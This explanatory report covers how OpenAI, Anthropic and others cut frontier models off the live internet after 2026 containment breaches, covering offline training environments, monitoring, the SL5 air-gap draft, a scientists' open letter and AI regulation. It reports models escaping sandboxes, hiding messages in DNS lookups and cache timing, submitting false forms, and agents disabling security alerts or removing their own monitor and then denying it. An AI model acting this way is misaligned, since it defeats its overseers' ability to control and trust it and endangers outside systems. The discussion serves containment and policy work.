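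Anthropic also updated its web tools to detect and block potentially unsafe behavior. In its tests, the blocking tools stopped all the cases it had just reported. This is a reasonable minimum standard, but the engineers already knew what had happened in those cases, so a tool that recognizes a false form submission may still miss a new kind of misbehavior.

The October restriction covers evaluations, while OpenAI's also covers frontier training. According to The Tribune, Anthropic is repairing training environments that reward workarounds and extending alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. These measures may make a model less likely to misuse an internet connection, but they don't remove the connection.

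### Inside OpenAI's offline environment

OpenAI calls its replacement for the live web an "offline world". It contains a large collection of web pages that the company has saved and indexed, so a search tool can find pages without contacting an outside search engine. Models can still run code and use browsers and other software, according to TuttoTech's *OpenAI ha deciso di addestrare i modelli di frontiera senza Internet* (2026). Models can communicate with other agents only through specific channels.

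Suppose a training task asks a model when a small museum opened. In this kind of system, the model types a query, and the search tool returns a list of matching stored pages. When the model opens one, a server inside OpenAI's network sends the saved copy, so the museum's real website never receives any traffic. The model can follow links to other stored pages, but if nobody saved the linked page, it gets an error or has to look elsewhere.

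A model can practise choosing search terms this way, as well as judging which source to trust, finding a fact in a long document and combining information from several pages. OpenAI says its models can also learn to use applications offline. Saved pages would not be enough for many applications, such as booking systems, because they have to respond to what the user enters. The developers would need a working copy or a simulation of the application inside the network.

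Stored pages also let every attempt at a task start from the same material. In reinforcement learning, a model often attempts the same task many times, and training favors the behavior that led to better results. If a live page changes or fails to load between attempts, one attempt may score better for reasons unrelated to the model's choices.

OpenAI sells organizations a product with similar drawbacks. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* recommends stored search for research on stable topics. Stored search is less suitable when users need the latest information, a guarantee that a particular page will be available, or evidence good enough for an audit. ChatGPT may be unable to retrieve a page that is missing from the collection. The training environment may contain different pages, but any stored collection will be out of date in some places and incomplete in others.

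Even a fairly complete collection can fail on long tasks. Suppose it holds 95% of the pages a model might request, and each page is missing independently of the others. It would have a 77% chance of holding every page for a task that needs five particular pages (0.95 to the fifth power), but only a 36% chance for a task that needs 20. Developers can choose tasks whose main sources they have stored, but the model may take a sensible route to the answer that they did not expect. If that route leads to a missing page, the training may discourage a good search.

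A stored web can't show a model what happens when its actions affect other people. On a live site, somebody may reply to a message, the last ticket may sell while the model is filling in a form, or the owner may block automated visitors. Developers can simulate only the events they think of.

A model that repeatedly submits false forms in an offline simulation, where they harm no one, could also learn to submit them on real sites. UK AISI's researchers found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that real people were simulated. Training mostly in simulations might strengthen that belief, unless developers also penalize actions that would be harmful on a real site. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's environment has this effect, but the possibility is a reason to test models carefully before they first use the live web.

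Offline hacking tests also lose some realism. OpenAI noted that UK AISI had left the internet on in its July exercise partly for this reason. In an offline test, the testers have to provide the tools in advance, so they can't measure whether the model can find them by itself.

### The remaining connections

Diario TI reports that OpenAI's training environment is not completely separate from outside networks because the company needs some connections to run and monitor experiments. According to Business Standard, OpenAI reduced the possible routes to the internet after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication.

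Metrics are measurements, such as a run's error rate or how busy its chips are, that engineers watch on a dashboard. Logs record what each program did and when, so the security team can investigate an alert. Authentication checks that a person or program is who they claim to be, for example before a machine sends them a private file. A company can run all these services inside its own network, but many use outside suppliers for at least some of them.

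A program can hide a message in a series of numbers, even over a connection that carries only measurements, just as the model in September hid its questions in DNS lookups. Filters can make such a channel slow and easier to notice by restricting the format, destination and amount of data, but it is much harder to prove that no hidden message can pass.

OpenAI tested the services that had kept a connection and still found weaknesses in almost all of them. The company says it has since patched software and tightened the network rules.

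OpenAI puts several barriers between its models and these services. It runs code in restricted containers and in microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly and contain little more than the task needs. It also divides the network into separate parts, filters traffic and checks the identity of programs that request access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI now requires the limits on an agent's access to hold even if the agent makes sustained, sophisticated attempts to bypass them. This is a much higher standard than that of many ordinary sandboxes, which only need to stop accidental access.

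OpenAI's stated goal is to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET. That goal leaves room for narrow connections that the company has approved, which an air gap would not.

### Monitoring and stopping a run

Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier reinforcement learning and on models used inside the company, and it did not monitor some other runs that used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also required monitoring for any use of the model with tools, whatever the purpose.

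The system starts with small detectors called activation classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's commands, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

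OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

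In September, detection was faster than the target. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had planned for the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff canceled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Better detectors would have done little to shorten this delay, because it came after the breach had been flagged.

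OpenAI has since described a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or an automatic rule. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, so researchers don't have to add it to each experiment. If the reviewer in September had had this control and used it immediately, the run could have ended within about 20 minutes of the breach.

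OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the most serious part of the attack. The test is weaker evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI knew about this one while it was expanding the system. By the end of October, the monitoring covered all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and staff use of the coding agent Codex.

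### Computing power and delays

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, not 20% of the company's total computing. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to changing its weights. The amount of computing needed for monitoring varied a lot between workloads.

In reinforcement learning, a model first produces attempts at a task, and the training program then uses the results to update the weights. If a run uses 70% of its computing for the attempts and 30% for the updates, monitoring that needs 20% as much computing as the attempts would add 0.20 × 70%, or 14%, to the total. If the company ran the monitoring on the same chips as the training, a 50-day run would take 57 days. The company could instead buy or reassign other chips and finish on time, at greater expense.

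Testing the barriers also uses computing power. OpenAI gave teams of agents isolated copies of its infrastructure to attack, and Diario TI, citing *Interesting Engineering*, reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. The company has reserved more computing power for further tests, and now considers the results when it decides whether frontier training can proceed. Unlike building an offline environment, this testing will have to be repeated as new models become better at finding flaws.

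The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but that doesn't measure how much research time OpenAI lost. The summer pause applied to reinforcement learning on models for release, while the September pause was broader. Some teams could work on other things, and others waited longer because engineers had not yet moved their workloads to the new environments. OpenAI has not published the total cost or the total number of working days lost.

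OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) describes safeguards at each stage from research to release. The company expects its safety-case process to slow releases, but thinks the stronger evidence of safe behavior is worth the delay.

### Conditions for restoring access

OpenAI said in its November post that frontier models in training still had no live internet access. Anthropic's condition in the table dates from October 9, and the company set no date for ending the restriction.

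| Restriction | Condition for lifting it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frontier training and most evaluations | Safeguards improve enough to justify broader access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's individual workloads that stopped in July and August | The workload meets the new security requirements | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations | Anthropic establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable | Anthropic |

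Neither company has published a numerical threshold for putting its models back online. OpenAI based its decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, the last of which is mostly outside its control. Even if its monitoring improved greatly, OpenAI would still have a reason to keep its models offline while they could easily break into many websites. Anthropic's condition depends mainly on its own work, so Anthropic could meet it sooner.

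A company could make such a condition more precise by setting a maximum rate of unauthorized actions, but showing that a rate is very low takes a lot of testing. If *n* independent runs produce no unauthorized action, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 3,000 clean runs would rule out rates above about one in 1,000, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million. The company would also have to repeat much of the work for each new model, since an older model's good behavior is limited evidence about a more capable one.

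### Where models still go online

A model that OpenAI trains offline may go online before the public can use it. OpenAI's November post says that once the company starts using a model internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company acknowledges that this is riskier than training, and relies more on the model's alignment, system safeguards and live monitoring to prevent harm. The monitoring is intended partly to stop models from sending sensitive information to unauthorized destinations.

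A researcher at OpenAI can therefore work on an online laptop, with help from an online model, while studying another model that can reach only stored pages. Released products also stay online. ChatGPT can still search the live web where an organization allows it, and OpenAI is building many of its new models to power agents that browse and use applications for customers. The restriction keeps a model off the live internet until after the training in which its behavior is least predictable.

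These policies also don't cover most of the places where people run AI models. They don't apply to other developers, including Meta and Moonshot AI, whose models also acted on outside computers during tests in 2026. A university or testing firm that runs a model on its own machines still chooses its own network settings.

### Outside checks on the new barriers

Public records support part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI reported software flaws to the affected programs' maintainers, and some maintainers have published fixes that anyone can inspect. But these records can't show whether the barriers work together as OpenAI describes, and Diario TI points out that the company's October post was not an independent audit.

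METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, have examined some of OpenAI's internal systems. On October 22 they reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, according to a Reuters account that Diario TI relays. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations said they had not verified the fixes.

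## Could a leading AI company work without the internet, and does any rule require it?

A leading AI company could probably do much of its research on an air-gapped network, but it would need special buildings and different working habits, and would have to run its commercial products elsewhere. No leading company is known to work this way, and none of the main laws and agreements on advanced AI requires it. The most detailed plan is the SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues dated March 2026 and released in May. Security staff from several AI companies helped with it, including Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, but the draft says contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

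### One network inside another

The draft describes an air-gapped network on which a company develops, trains and internally uses models. Encrypted links can connect offices and data centers in different cities within the same network. Data on each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one still has to defeat the other.

This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the weights of "covered models", the ones a company decides need SL5 protection, and the machines that use those weights directly. Each enclave has to fit in a single building. It runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers can't run code in it interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. The draft sets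 no figure for this limit because the right one depends on the attacker and the size of the model.

Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, but they use the term loosely, because an enclave receives code from the surrounding network and sends results back.

The limit on outgoing data could make it very hard to train one model in several places. Two enclaves can't have a direct network connection, so any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step. If a step takes ten seconds, they exchange updates 8,640 times a day, while a courier might make one delivery. The draft suggests, as speculation, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites synchronize once a day by drive. If this doesn't work, a company may have to fit its largest training runs into one building.

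Links between sites are also a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series.

### Buildings, chips and people

The draft requires all the machines on the network, and all the desks from which people use it, to be in areas called Red Zones. These follow the American government's standards for rooms where intelligence staff handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Red Zones have no windows unless safety rules require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through two interlocking doors that let in one person at a time. A company can have ordinary internet-connected offices in the same building if those offices have no network path to the protected information.

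Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a skilled spy can sometimes decode, so the draft requires shielding around the rooms and a second layer around the racks that process covered models. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these emissions to send out a message.

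The chips need features that current products only partly have. An SL5 chip would prove its identity before receiving any data, decrypt the weights only inside itself, and block the computer around it from reading its memory. It would also encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't built to stop physical attacks. An intruder could also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. The draft mentions two research approaches to this problem but no finished solution.

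The draft has five levels of clearance for staff. Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the one for American government clearances, and the company interviews people at the top two levels and their references. Staff at the third level and above report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth and fifth also notify the company of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on where they work after leaving. A private company can't consult government intelligence files, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that its vetting would be good enough without official help. Privacy laws in states such as California may also limit how closely the company can watch employees.

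One clearance rule seems hard to apply to a large research staff. Only people with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. But the draft describes the highest clearance as being for custodians of the weights, presumably a small group. A company with 500 researchers on the network would have to clear most of them to that level or have custodians escort them all day.

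The supply-chain rules cover hardware and data. The company has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and check critical parts for tampering, for example with X-rays. It also has to treat outside data as a possible attack, because a poisoned training document could plant hidden behavior in a model. Software screens new data in a separate staging area, and people review anything it flags.

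If a company brought in a billion web documents and the software flagged one in 1,000, human reviewers would have a million to read. At a minute each, that would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The draft lets companies review a sample instead, and states that no known screening method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

### A day on the isolated network

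Suppose a researcher in San Francisco with the highest clearance studies how a covered model works internally. The researcher leaves their phone and smartwatch in a locker, passes through the double doors and sits down at a wired computer in a windowless room. Whoever arrives first has to wait for a second authorized person.

The day before, the researcher asked for a newly published paper and its dataset. The paper passed screening, but the software flagged some of the data, so the dataset stays in the staging area until somebody reviews it. The researcher reads the paper and asks the company's best model to write an experiment that tests the paper's main idea on a small model. The large model runs in an enclave and sends back only its answer, perhaps without the reasoning behind it, to save bandwidth. The experiment then runs in a restricted virtual machine on the wider network. Nobody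 has to review the code first, because the draft is meant to allow quick trials there.

In the afternoon, the researcher wants to examine the covered model itself. The code for this has to run inside the enclave, so the researcher must submit it for testing and signing, and resubmit it if it contains a mistake. The results are also slow to export. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, one token yields 2 megabytes of internal data, and a document of 1,000 tokens yields 2 gigabytes. At an outgoing limit of 10 megabits per second, that data takes 27 minutes to leave the enclave. A thousand documents would take 18.5 days, even if nobody else used the connection. The researcher therefore has to do the analysis inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

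To video call a university colleague, the researcher walks to an ordinary office in the same building and uses an internet-connected computer, without mentioning anything secret. The researcher can't work on the isolated network from home, because access is allowed only inside a Red Zone.

This researcher loses a lot of time. A colleague who trains small models on the wider network would lose less time, and mostly from being unable to download files or look things up at their desk. The burden would fall most heavily on people who study the strongest models directly, including many safety researchers.

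### Why the draft aims for 2028 or 2029

Thiergart and colleagues wrote mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. A state that stole a model that could automate AI research could use it to develop better ones.

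The SL5 draft is meant to let a company switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not call for companies to disconnect now. Six months is far too little time to build a shielded building, vet hundreds of people or design a chip. Chip makers have to plan security features before they finalize a design, years before the chip goes on sale, so a company that asks for them afterwards has to wait for the next generation. The first version of the draft mainly covers these slow items.

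RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and Thiergart guessed in 2025 that most companies were two or three levels below it. The most recent general assessment is the SL5 Task Force's undated web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Task Force says there that current best practice falls short of SL5, and it expects that on the present path companies will automate AI research before they reach that level. The page is probably older than the draft, since it lists about 50 participants and the draft lists 100 in the technical group alone. People who campaign for better security have some reason to emphasize the gap, but no company has publicly claimed to have closed it. The nearest known step toward closing it is Anthropic's small prototype of an isolated research environment.

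If OpenAI had automated researchers in early 2028 and the industry did not reach SL5 until the end of 2029, the most valuable models would have weaker protection for nearly two years.

The draft mostly addresses theft. It treats a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a kind of insider threat and argues that the defenses largely overlap, but this version contains no measures specific to such a model. In October 2026, a large group of scientists started instead from the danger posed by the model itself.

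### The scientists' letter

Scientists called in an open letter for companies to keep AI models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet at first. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard textbook. More than 200 researchers had signed when NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* appeared, and 499 had signed by October 19, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that one signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said models breaking out of isolation during tests had directly prompted the letter.

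dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. The first is for organizations that develop, deploy or test these models to adopt strong containment immediately and "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models." The second is an international body that would set standards for safer ways of giving models access to the internet, and would keep a record of containment failures. The third would make organizations report such failures to that body, which would eventually publish them.

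The signatories want models to start out isolated and to get wider access once there are agreed methods for allowing it, so they aren't proposing a permanent ban on connected models. For models that stay connected, according to InfoCom, they want companies to consider how poorly anyone can predict a model's behavior when deciding what it may do.

The effect of the first recommendation depends on whether it covers deployed models and on what "air gapping" means. NDTV describes it as a call to disconnect models during testing, but the quoted wording also covers organizations that deploy them. Many leading models can find flaws in software, so the broader reading would take a large share of commercial AI products offline. NDTV explains air gapping as physical disconnection, while dpa-AFX also counts logical isolation. OpenAI's offline training environment keeps a few outside connections, so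 it might nearly satisfy the looser definition but wouldn't meet the physical one.

### Why software barriers may not be enough

The case for a physical gap is that people keep finding new ways through the other barriers. The agents that OpenAI set to attack its own research systems after the September breach found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. They could also signal to each other by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long it took to load, as ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. With a physical gap, an agent that got through all these barriers still could not reach an outside website.

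Monitoring can also fail. In early October, an agent doing internal programming work at OpenAI switched off alerts meant for the security team, and another removed its own monitoring program and then denied doing so. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports OpenAI's explanation that both agents had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission. A company can fix this weakness, but monitoring is a poor final safeguard if agents can edit the programs that monitor them.

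AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that computer security will probably need years to become strong enough for reliable containment, while AI is improving much faster. If so, companies can't just wait for better sandboxes. OpenAI's exercise gives some reason to doubt this forecast, because the models that found the flaws also helped fix them. It is unsettled whether such models help attackers or defenders more, and a company that disconnects doesn't have to predict which.

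Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who didn't sign the letter, called the incidents engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat. His view partly overlaps with that of the signatories, who blame poor cybersecurity as well as the models' behavior. Someone who doesn't believe that AI might destroy humanity can still support isolated tests, because a physical gap is a remedy for engineering failures.

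### Moving to Iowa

According to Clubic, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that if a company isolated its servers from the internet, its research teams would practically have to move into the data centers, in Iowa or elsewhere. Data centers are often far from where researchers live, and a company that sent its staff there would probably lose some of them to competitors.

The SL5 draft allows the network to include a secure office in San Francisco, connected to a distant data center by an encrypted link, so researchers would have to come to the office but not to the data center. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure anyone can secure such long-distance links against a top intelligence agency. The links are less of a worry for containing a model, because they lead only to other sites on the same network. An agent would have to break the encryption equipment or the network's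 routing to reach anything else.

Adler also doubted that a company acting alone would gain enough to justify the burden. His argument is strong for theft. Suppose four companies have equally powerful models, a hostile state needs only one of them, and it has an independent 50% chance of stealing each. The chance that it gets at least one is 94%. If one company makes its model impossible to steal, the chance falls only to 88%. That company protects its own secrets, which may be very valuable to it, but makes the world only slightly safer.

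By contrast, one company can reduce accidents by acting alone. If four companies each cause ten break-ins a year and one of them isolates its models completely, the total falls from 40 to 30 even if the others change nothing. Containing its models therefore protects outsiders, even though competitors may benefit from the company's slower pace.

### Pace and customers

A company that isolates itself would probably fall behind, at least for a while. If isolation slowed its research by 20%, the company would be almost five months behind a connected competitor after two years. The 20% is only an illustration, and the draft gives no estimate. In a field where a model can lose its lead within weeks, even a much smaller slowdown could cost a company customers and staff.

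Supporters of SL5 have two answers. First, a company can prepare now and disconnect later, so that it bears most of the inconvenience only when it decides the danger justifies it. Second, the inconvenience should shrink as models take over more of the research. Commuting and going without a phone don't inconvenience an AI agent. It needs computing power, data and permission to run experiments, all of which the draft's wider network provides. People would still have to decide what to study and bring in new material from outside, so some of the delay would remain.

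Serving customers is a harder problem because a model the company sells access to has to run on a connected system, where a thief can try to steal its weights. An SL5 network can therefore fully protect only models the company doesn't sell access to.

Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less over time, because companies will earn more by using their most advanced models for internal research than by serving customers with them. A company might keep its strongest model on the isolated network and sell a smaller one trained with its help. But today's AI companies depend on selling access to models near the frontier, and investors may not accept a plan to keep the best one isolated. People the model could help, including those who defend computer networks, would also have no access to it.

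### Cheap preparations

In *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), Yonatan Cale proposes small projects that a company could begin years before it disconnects from the internet. He chose projects that should have little effect on productivity, and thinks a busy security team could hand many of them to other people.

Some of them take time, so a company could start now, for example by installing extra network cables in its building and leaving them unused. Others reveal what would go wrong. With employees' consent, the company could record which websites they use and look for a substitute for each. It could download Wikipedia, for example, and give some employees a separate computer for social media to see whether they like it. A list of the sites that people need would also make the eventual cost much easier to estimate.

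The third kind needs several attempts. If the company wants a safer way for engineers to use model weights, it can build a simple version and ask a few engineers to try it. When the engineers complain that it is too slow, they go back to the old way while the designers improve it. Cale warns that an emergency would leave no time for these trials.

His examples are deliberately small and don't replace the buildings, chips and vetting in the SL5 draft, but they weaken the claim that a company must either accept the full disruption at once or do nothing. The hurried switch to offline evaluations and training in 2026 went much as he had warned.

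AI companies can also improve security without an air gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that, until there is a standard for AI data centers, operators start from the strictest general set of controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. It also recommends tightly restricting access to the storage that holds checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and isolating the management network, which administrators use to control the machines. An intruder on that network can often bypass other protections.

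NIST has released a first public draft on the security of AI data centers, which the law firm Wiley described in August 2026 in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft follows the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Companies don't have to follow the draft's recommendations.

### What the rules ask for

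No US federal law specifically governs advanced AI models, as NDTV notes, and the administration opposes binding rules that could slow the industry. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few American states, and mostly require companies to assess their risks, write down how they will manage them, and report serious incidents.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Isolation | Disclosure | Outside audit |
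|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is; companies choose whether to sign the code | No air gap; "adequate" security, with sandboxes among the code's measures | Safety documents and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | A public safety framework; certain incidents, to the state | No |
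| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | A public safety framework; incidents, to the state | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, as of May 2026 | Still a bill then | No | A safety framework | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | No public reporting duty announced | Yes, but voluntary |

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. A company that signs it decides which attackers its security must stop, subject to certain minimums, and then applies measures such as encryption, limits on access to weights, and sandboxes, or equally good alternatives. The company could choose an air gap, but it can satisfy the code without one. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, responded to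 the scientists' letter that the Act already provides sufficient protection, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*. Whether it does depends largely on how strictly her officials interpret the Act's requirement for "adequate" protection.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They can be fined if they don't follow it. If a company promised in its framework to test dangerous models offline, California law would require it to do so. But the law doesn't require that promise, and the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less.

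The EU and California also differ on which incidents a company must report. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models, which would seem to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. SB 53 covers stolen weights and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that most of the break-ins in 2026 fell outside these definitions. California keeps individual reports confidential, while the scientists want such reports to become public eventually.

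High thresholds are common in AI safety rules. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that a safety bill proposed by Anthropic would apply only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents in 2026 came close to that, though other companies could still learn from them as warnings.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the act's original version required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement after the industry objected. As it stood in May 2026, the Illinois bill required the largest companies to write a safety framework, follow it and let outside auditors check that they did. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although OpenAI had backed a much weaker one a month earlier.

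An auditor under such a law would check a company against the company's own framework, not against SL5. Such an audit could still be useful. For example, an auditor who tried to load a web page from Irregular's test machines would have found the connection that Claude used. But if the framework doesn't cover network access, the auditor may have no reason to try.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no means of enforcement, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise to "self-police". A company that signed it could keep every model online without breaking any law.

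The scientists' international body could eventually set a common rule, which would also answer Adler's point about acting alone. Governments would have to agree on which models the rule covers and let inspectors into buildings designed to keep people out. Even the SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether that provides meaningful assurance as an open question.
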